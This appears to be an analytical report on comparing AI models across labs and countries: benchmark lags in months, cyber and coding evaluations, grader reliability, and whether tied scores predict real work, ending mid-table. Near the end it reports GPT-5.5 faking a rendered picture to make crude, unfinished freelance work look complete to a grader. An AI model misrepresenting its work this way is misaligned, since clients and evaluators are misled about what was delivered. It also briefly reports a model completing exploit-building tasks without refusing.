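Z.ai released GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as capable in cyber security as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber security, which CAISI measured on a separate scale.

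Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were within about 2 points on GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests. But Opus 4.8 led by 5 points on FrontierScience, 9 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 12 on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 on PortBench. It also led by 17 points on ExploitBench, which was new to the suite. ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack they build from each.

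GLM-5.2 looks much more like DeepSeek V4 Pro, scoring within about 2 points of it on all seven tests where both have full results. Even so, CAISI matched DeepSeek with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. GLM-5.2 scored higher on the cyber test, 39% to 32%, although CAISI had estimated DeepSeek's result from only some of the challenges. The suite had also changed, and the July table no longer includes ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek's worst test relative to Opus 4.6.

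Two Chinese models that are nearly equal can also have lags that differ by months. If several American models released over a few months are close together on the scale, a small difference in a Chinese model's score changes which of them it resembles most.

### The same pattern in 2025

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the American models' lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

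Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot, and published the results alongside those of the earlier models. Four of its eight tests are enough to show the pattern:

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 87.5% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 93.1% | 75.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 56.2% | 25.4% |
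| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 40.0% | 16.7% |

Kimi K2 Thinking matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and was slightly ahead on SMT, but was 33 points behind on Cybench. DeepSeek R1 was within 3 points of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro but 57 points behind on Cybench. MMLU-Pro was close to saturated, since all seven models in the full table scored between 85% and 91%.

From R1 to GLM-5.2, Chinese models came closest to the American frontier in knowledge, science or mathematics and were further behind at agentic work. If a new Chinese model ties with an American one in mathematics, an evaluator therefore has some reason to expect the Chinese model to be weaker at agentic work. The fourth premise of the original argument fails because skill in mathematics does not track general capability equally for Chinese and American models.

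The pattern may have little to do with nationality, though, since GPT-5.4 mini has it too. GPT-5 and Opus 4, from rival American labs, also tied on MMLU-Pro but were 27 points apart on Cybench. Model size, cost or a lab's priorities could explain the difference just as well as nationality.

### Objections to the evaluations

Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 7.7 percentage points in the domain-weighted average of all nine tests. The lead falls to 4.0 points without PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which outsiders cannot rerun. It falls to 0.6 points after also removing the cyber test, on which CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample.

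The usual answer is that a published test soon loses its value. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with the centre, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but the experiments on contamination and practice support the point. The cyber test is public, so anyone with enough computing power could run all 285 challenges on DeepSeek and replace the estimate.

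A second complaint is that the US government has a stake in the outcome. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and there is good reason to suspect one. When the 2025 evaluation came out, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". A NIST presentation (2026) lists supporting the adoption of American AI abroad among CAISI's areas of focus. CAISI also depends on voluntary cooperation from the American companies whose models it uses for comparison. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

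CAISI's methods offer some protection against bias. It fixed the suite in advance and ran the Chinese models with the settings their developers recommend, including the Z.ai prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. It has also published findings that favor Chinese companies. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that V4 was usually cheaper. In CAISI's July tests, none of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. The original choice of domains and tests could still be biased, since CAISI knew roughly where Chinese models were weak when it made that choice.

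The domains reflect the centre's mandate. Cyber security and software engineering together make up two-fifths of the weight, and none of the nine tests covers writing, image understanding or ordinary office work. Changing the weights alone would not change the result much. If mathematics counted for half of the total and the other four domains shared the rest equally, Opus 4.6 would still lead DeepSeek by about 4 percentage points. Adding new domains could change the result more, in either direction.

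For the July report, CAISI also tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. The public versions block some of that work, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks in a separate safeguards test. For someone who wants help with an attack, the American lead may be smaller than the capability scores suggest.

Other estimates of the lag are shorter but still put American models ahead. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's figure of about four months for Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder objects that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, whereas the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. The two charts may conflict less than they seem to, because CAISI describes the American lead as roughly eight months over time, and a constant lag in months produces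 a growing gap in points whenever progress speeds up.

### Later tests

CAISI's next two assessments of Chinese models covered only cyber security. The first, in July, was a study of Kimi K3 done jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. The second, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

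When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it claimed the model could find bugs about as well as the leading American models. GLM-5.3 reportedly beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test built around real software flaws (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). It did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests, so its lead on one cyber benchmark did not extend to cybersecurity as a whole.

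## How the measured gap between two models depends on the test

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. It beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's five-week-old Claude Fable 5 on some tests, but trailed a model from December 2025 on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

### Kimi K3 from test to test

Moonshot AI published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks alongside its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) counted 30 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a passage that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quoted in *Import AI 465*.

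Such counts depend on which tests the developer includes. Of the 35 benchmarks, 12 cover vision, 12 agentic work, eight coding, and three knowledge and reasoning. None covers cyber security, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among them. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35. If Moonshot had added ten tests on which K3 lost, K3 would have won 19 of 45, less than half.

The coding score in the table is Moonshot's own, and the Chinese technology blog 老编聊科技 lists it with the web design ratings in *Kimi K3实测* (2026). The office work ratings come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The last two rows come from joint tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

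| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend Code Arena (web design, Elo-style points) | 1679 | Fable 5: 1631 |
| SWE Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42 | Fable 5: 35 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects, Elo-style points) | 1543 | Fable 5: 1574 |
| Simulated network attack (average step reached, of 32) | 17 | Most cyber-capable US models: 28.5 |
| ExploitBench (tasks completed at the highest level, of 41) | 0 | Most cyber-capable models: 20 on average |

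By the usual Elo formula, K3's 48-point lead in web design means that people would prefer its page to Fable 5's only about 57% of the time.

K3's score of zero on ExploitBench counts only the highest level of success. With credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. A model with a true success rate of 7% at the highest level would fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty, but even 7% is far below the leaders' 49%. In the simulated network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their outer safeguards.

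K3 roughly tied with Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where K3 scored 57. On AA-Briefcase, K3 led Opus 4.8 by 196 points, although its work was slightly less well presented. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 was probably about 9 points ahead, an estimate based on its 17-point lead over GLM-5.2 in CAISI's earlier report.

Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular benchmarks in a way that harmed its ability to generalise. That would fit the weak cyber results, but Clark does not test the idea, and works for Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. K3 may instead have had less training in cyber security than in coding and office work.

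The gap can vary as much within one field. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored about the same as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting software flaws, with 84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. In a six-hour test of the same kind of work, it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247.

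### From scores to months

People often express the gap between two models as a lag in months, measured either backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leading models reached the trailing model's current score. The forward-looking lag is how long the trailing developer will take to reach the leaders' current score. Analysts can calculate the first from past results, but the second is a forecast. Published lags are usually backward-looking.

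scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single underlying ability from many benchmarks. Each range comes from the release dates of two American models. On the first index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8, released 49 days before it, and Fable 5, released 37 days before it. On the second, it fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were 5.3 and 4.4 months old.

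These ranges leave out the uncertainty in K3's own score, so they are not error bars. The ECI score, a preliminary estimate by scaling01, was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI's own general estimate, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), equates an average gap of 8 ECI points with four months, or about 2 points a month. At that rate, K3's interval spans about two months, more than twice the width of the published range.

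When models are nearly tied, a small change in score can also change the measured lag abruptly. GPT-5.5, one of the two models that Artificial Analysis called comparable to K3, came out in April. If K3 had scored slightly lower on the Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5.5, its lag would have been nearly three months.

The rest of the disagreement comes from what the indices test. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI estimate for K3 used competition mathematics, FrontierMath, chess puzzles and graduate science questions, among others. On FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it relies less on hand-chosen weights, but people still choose its benchmarks, and a set with a lot of mathematics and chess is no more neutral than one with a lot of coding.

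The two indices disagree less about K3's ability than the lags suggest. Before K3 had results from Epoch AI, scaling01 used the usual relation between the indices to predict K3's ECI score from its Artificial Analysis score. The prediction was 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. The later estimate of 155.5 is near the lower end of that interval.

Edwards and Emberson's four-month figure is an average for the best open-weight models from January to May 2026, so it does not include K3. Epoch AI's later estimates, listed in *Open-weight models*, cover narrower skills.

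### Estimates of the open-weight lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He measured each lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded the open-weight model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) uses a version of the ECI restricted to cyber security.

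The UK AISI based its July estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on its own cyber tests. These included 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and long exercises in simulated networks. Epoch AI also measured a lag on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
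| Raschka, December | Overall capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Overall capability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cyber security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models generally | About 7 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
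| Edwards and Emberson, May | Overall capability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |

The first and third rows concern different models, so the difference between them does not show that open-weight models are three or four months further behind in cyber security than in general. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Lee and Barry's estimate, and Moonshot had removed security material from its training, so its overall lag is a poor guide to its lag in cyber security.

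By contrast, CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber security. AISI's results on short tasks agree with the four-month figure, and both evaluators matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. In AISI's main simulated network, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is more than two months older than Opus 4.6. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. If the problem is planning, the longer lag would reflect general agentic ability as much as cyber skill.

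The estimates also measure the lag from different dates. AISI compares the release dates of the open and closed models. Raschka counts back from the day of the comparison, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December, although its score stayed the same. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, describe the cyber lag by comparing today's best open-weight model with closed models from "6-7 months ago". Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so up to two months of that lag may have accumulated after the launch.

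The phrase "Within 93 Days" in the headline of EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) is easy to misread. Moonshot took at most 64 days to match Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model in the comparison, and the other 29 days passed afterwards.

Raschka's figures also include Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out. Moonshot had planned to release them by 27 July. If it did so that day, K3 was 84 days behind when Moonshot announced it. Counted the same way, K3's lag on the Intelligence Index was 37 days, because Fable 5 was the first closed model with a higher score. Artificial Analysis publishes both indices, so the measured lag can more than double depending on which of one firm's indices is used.

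### Why months are a treacherous unit

A backward-looking lag does not depend on how far ahead the current leader is. On Raschka's chart, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337. If Fable 5.2 had scored 400, Kimi's lag would still be 93 days, because the lag is counted from the date a closed model first reached 337. A breakthrough at the frontier leaves the lag unchanged at first, and the lag then grows a day at a time until the next strong open-weight model comes out.

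A one-month lag is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Lyptus Research measured the length, in human working time, of the cyber tasks that AI models can handle. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*, that length had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. If open-weight models could always handle tasks half as long as the leading models can, they would be 9.8 months behind at the slower pace and 5.7 months behind at the faster one, even though the ratio between their task lengths had not changed.

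This makes it harder to interpret AISI's finding that the cyber lag narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Open-weight models may have partly caught up, or the frontier may have moved faster, so that a gap of the same size took fewer months to cover. AISI could distinguish these explanations by also reporting the gap in success rates on a fixed set of tasks.

General capability has sped up as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, more than the earlier trend predicted. scaling01 puts Fable 5, released five months earlier, at 160. The increase is nearly 3 points a month, compared with the 2 points implied by Edwards and Emberson's average. An 8-point gap therefore represented four months of progress in the spring, but less than three by November.

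Forward-looking lags are even more sensitive to the pace of progress. In July, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 161 on the ECI, in March 2027. That is 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The same trend lines gave a shorter backward-looking lag, about six months, because the American line was rising faster than the Chinese one.

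By 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Fable 5's ECI score is close to Mythos Preview's, so a Chinese model may have caught up in about seven months instead of 11. But K3 had a shorter lag on the Progress Index than on the ECI, and K3.1 Pro may too, so the prediction could still be right for the ECI.

Another approach is to measure afterwards how long open-weight models took to catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each, because old tests become too easy. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. This method avoids forecasting, but the time to match an era's first model can shrink while the gap to the current leader grows, because the leading labs may have built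 better models by then.

### Different profiles among the American leaders

The leading American models also have different strengths and weaknesses, even when their overall scores are close. In autumn 2026, for example, they differed in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a model that always declined when it didn't know would score zero.

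The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The approximate index scores are based on the differences the firm reports between models.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Guesses when it cannot answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
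| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About 50 | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon differ by about 2 points on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than five times as often when it lacks the right answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest index score in the table and guesses least often.

A model can have a lower guessing rate than another and still know fewer of the answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It answered 11% of the rest wrongly, which is its guessing rate, and declined the others. That makes about 5% of all questions wrong and 37% declined. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a guessing rate of 50%, so it must have got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It knew more of the answers than Carbon but gave almost four times as many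 wrong ones. Opus is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better if it does more.

Models that tie on the index can also guess at very different rates. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 in early September, but Astra's guessing rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%. Astra was also about 80 points better than Sol on AA-Briefcase and about 80 points worse on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, though both tests are meant to resemble professional work.

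Ties can also disappear when an evaluator updates its tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in early September, dropping the saturated GPQA Diamond and adding office projects and questions about long documents. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 53 on that version at the end of the month (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On the next version, introduced in late October, Astra scored about 57 and Argon about 50.

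Different indices can rank the same two models in opposite orders. On the early September version of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 5 points. On the ECI in October, Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6 Astra joint first with Opus 5.5, ahead of Fable 5.1, which scored 166. That lead may be within the ECI's margin of error, since the index's interval for the earlier Fable 5 ran from 158 to 165.

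## Whether models that tie on tests do equally well in real work

A company choosing between two models with the same index score wants to know which will do its work better. Psychologists who design hiring tests face a similar problem. They judge a test partly by its predictive validity, which is how well its scores forecast an outcome outside the test, such as job performance.

A stricter standard is incremental validity, or how much the score improves predictions we could make without it. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, applied both standards to four common-sense benchmarks, using 23 open-weight models from six families. They used the scores to predict performance on eight tasks that seem to need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. Adding the benchmark scores to model size and other test results consistently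 improved predictions for only a few of these tasks. Corrected versions of the benchmarks, with faulty questions removed or reworded, predicted no better than the originals.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes judging AI agents by how well their ranking on familiar tasks matches their ranking on new ones. In recent competitions, rankings changed when organisers switched from public tasks to hidden ones.

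### Code that passes its tests

The clearest comparison of tied models comes from programming. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts, and these four worked on three of the projects in the benchmark. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, and it counted every patch that failed the automated tests as rejected.

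Three of the five models almost tied on the automated tests. The last two columns give each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time.

| Model | Issues passed, of 95 | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |

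Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times GPT-5's by the automated tests and about four times GPT-5's by the maintainers' decisions. Opus 4 also moves ahead of GPT-5 by the maintainers' decisions. From the reasons for rejection, METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which includes avoiding wordy code and following a project's conventions. Automated tests check whether code works, so they miss most problems with its quality.

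The horizons make the difference look more certain than it is. METR warns that they are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that had passed the tests, depending on the model. If they rejected half of Sonnet 4.5's passing patches and two-thirds of GPT-5's, they would have accepted fixes for 33% and 21% of the issues, respectively. That 12-point gap is the widest the range allows, and its 95% interval is about 13 points either way, so it could be due to chance, although comparing the models issue by issue would narrow the interval.

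METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The AI models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with style. GPT-5's weakness may therefore be due more to how it was prompted than to a lack of ability.

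Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test for one particular fix, so the test may reject other valid fixes. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

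Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Opus 4, as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of cases. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, which by the paper's definition excludes ties. Opus had the best results of all the models, so GPT-5's figure with ties must be between 39.0% and 47.6%, at most 9 points behind. Opus did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, while Opus most often lost because it didn't follow instructions.

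A longer prompt with instructions to check files for visual faults raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points, which is more than half of the largest gap consistent with the figures.

Whether two models tie can also depend on how the evaluator counts draws. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, list later GDPval results for two versions of GPT-5.2. When draws with the human counted as successes, the Pro version scored 74% and the standard version, at its highest effort setting, scored 71%. When only wins counted, the scores were 60% and 50%.

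GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary information. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 projects, most of them real freelance jobs, including animations, floor plans and product designs. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

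Grok 4, from xAI, and Sonnet 4.5 tied at 2.1%, with five successful projects each. Sonnet's five were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858, but one expensive project could account for the difference. In direct comparisons across all the projects, Grok was 27 Elo-style points ahead, so evaluators would prefer its work about 54% of the time. Both models failed almost every project, so their tie is as uninformative as a tie at a perfect score.

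### Models with similar index scores

By 2026, models could do enough of this work to make comparing them more useful. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for three newer models on the same freelance projects. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents do interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

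The table pairs models from rival labs that were within about two points of each other on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Pair | Index scores | Kind of work | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon | About 62 and 60 | GDPx | 19.3% and 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 and 60 | GDPx | 12% and 10.9% |
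| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Both slightly below 57 | Freelance projects | 8.3% and 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 | 52 and 51 | Interpretability research | 65.4 and 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48 and 47 | Interpretability research | 57.3 and 59.6 |

Four of the five pairs stayed close, but in the first pair GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 4 Carbon. If we treat each task as pass or fail, that gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval of about ±7 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

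The pairs that stayed close could still differ a good deal. On the freelance projects, the same calculation puts Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 2 points, plus or minus 5. The lead could be as large as 7 points, which is more than GPT-5.5 scored.

GDPx may even understate Astra's lead over Carbon, because Astra's safety filters block some work in cyber security, biology and alignment, and GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. Kan and colleagues also published a ranking without those three fields, and they consider either version defensible. A model that refuses biology work is useless to a buyer who needs it, however capable the model is. But Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at software engineering although it ranks first overall, so a software company that relied on the total could choose badly. They also picked fields where they expect the best models to be worth the most money and left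 out others, such as government and real estate, so Astra's lead may not carry over to ordinary office work.

### When rank does predict success

Across a wider range of models, higher-ranked ones tend to do better work. The four models in *SAEScientist-Bench* ranked in nearly the same order as on the index, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A random ordering of four models would match the index at least that well one time in six, so this result alone is weak support. On two of the three skills that make up the overall score, the correlation was only 0.40.

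*ProfBench* (2025) tested models on writing reports in four professional fields. The ranking of models in each field correlated with the overall ranking at 0.79 to 0.91, although each field counts towards the overall ranking, which raises these figures. Models that wrote better reports in one field usually did so in the others.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) built a separate benchmark for each occupation and compared the results with GDPval scores for the same occupation. The average rank correlation was 0.67, and the new benchmarks matched or beat existing general ones in most comparisons. At that correlation, the earlier formula for ties implies that models tied on an occupation's benchmark would still have about 74% of the usual spread in their GDPval scores.

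A tie on an academic exam is much weaker evidence about office work than a tie on an agentic test. In one of Zhu's analyses, GDPval, which tests office work, had a loading of 0.84 on a factor for agentic and work-like tasks but only 0.13 on one for academic knowledge.

Capability indices have changed to reflect this. Artificial Analysis now gives knowledge work a quarter of the weight in its index, and its main coding test combines automated tests with a rubric, so code that runs may still not pass. These changes should make the index a better guide to real work. They also make its agreement with other work tests less surprising, since it now contains similar tasks.

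### When people do the work with AI

In most workplaces, a person prompts the model, checks its answer and edits it. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a randomised trial in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks alone or with one of 13 models. Experts graded the results out of 7.

Each year of model progress cut the time people needed for a task by about 8%, which supports the view that better models are more useful at work. On analysis and writing tasks, however, people who used a model earned an average grade of about 4.3, whichever model they had. The weakest models working alone earned about 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest about 5 to 6, so people improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse.

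So models that performed very differently on their own produced work of equal quality when these people used them. If that holds elsewhere, the choice between two tied models matters less to a company whose staff rewrite everything than to one that lets the model work unsupervised. However, participants had only a basic chat window, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. If the 500 people were split evenly among the 14 groups, each group had about 36, which is too few to compare two particular models.

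*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collected 28 documented cases of ordinary use in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark scores were often not reliably useful. The cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how common such failures are or whether tied models fail equally often.

### What users prefer

Sales and usage figures are a poor measure of quality, because people also choose a model for its price or speed, or because they already use it. Blind comparisons remove some of these influences. On the website LMArena, users see two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI abstract puzzles did not necessarily do better in these votes. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025)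 studied the link between benchmarks and human preferences more systematically, but with only four models, all from Meta's Llama 2 family. Neither paper shows whether users like rival labs' models equally well when those models tie on a benchmark, and good evidence of this is missing.

Users' preferences can also conflict with measured performance. In November 2026, many users on social media praised Google's Gemini 4 Neon and criticised GPT-6.2 Astra, although Neon scored 10.1% on GDPx and Astra 19.3%. Kan and colleagues say this is because Astra is unpleasant to work with and most of these users don't have problems hard enough to need it. If they are right about the second point, Neon may be the better model for those users.

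### Tools and graders

All these results depend on the tools each model is given. In the first round of freelance projects, GPT-5 completed four with command-line tools and two with a simulated desktop. In the 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its own developer's coding tool and let a second AI agent criticise the work before submission. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, almost twice as many as Opus 4.8, but it had a budget of $150 per project while the others had $50. The evaluators raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have left too many projects unfinished. Its lead might be smaller on a $50 budget.

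Graders add a further complication, because their mistakes make models look more alike. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Suppose that every verdict is either "better" or "worse", and that each grader independently gives the right one with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which gives q = 0.82. A true gap between two models' win rates shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1, or 0.65, so a 10-point gap would appear as 6.5 points. Averaging more graders' verdicts reduces the random error but does not undo the shrinkage.

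The grading method also matters. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Lawyers who compared pieces in pairs recovered the intended order much better than those who scored each piece against a list of criteria.

Disagreement matters less when evaluators compare averages over many tasks. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts agreed on which of two research reports was better only 55% of the time. Automated scores correlated at only 0.25 with human judgments of individual reports, but at 0.70 with human judgments of whole systems after the researchers excluded one system.

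Automated graders can rank models correctly and still misjudge the gaps between their scores. The Center for AI Safety built one for the freelance projects, and its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.90. But it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human evaluators accepted 8.3% and 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished, which a grader could discover only by opening the file.

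## What evaluators and governments can infer from comparisons between labs

A company that wrongly treats two models as equal can usually switch to the other one later. Governments and AI developers also compare models to decide on chip exports or safety assessments, where mistakes are harder to undo. "Equally capable" has a different meaning in each decision:

| Decision | What the evaluator needs to compare |
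|---|---|
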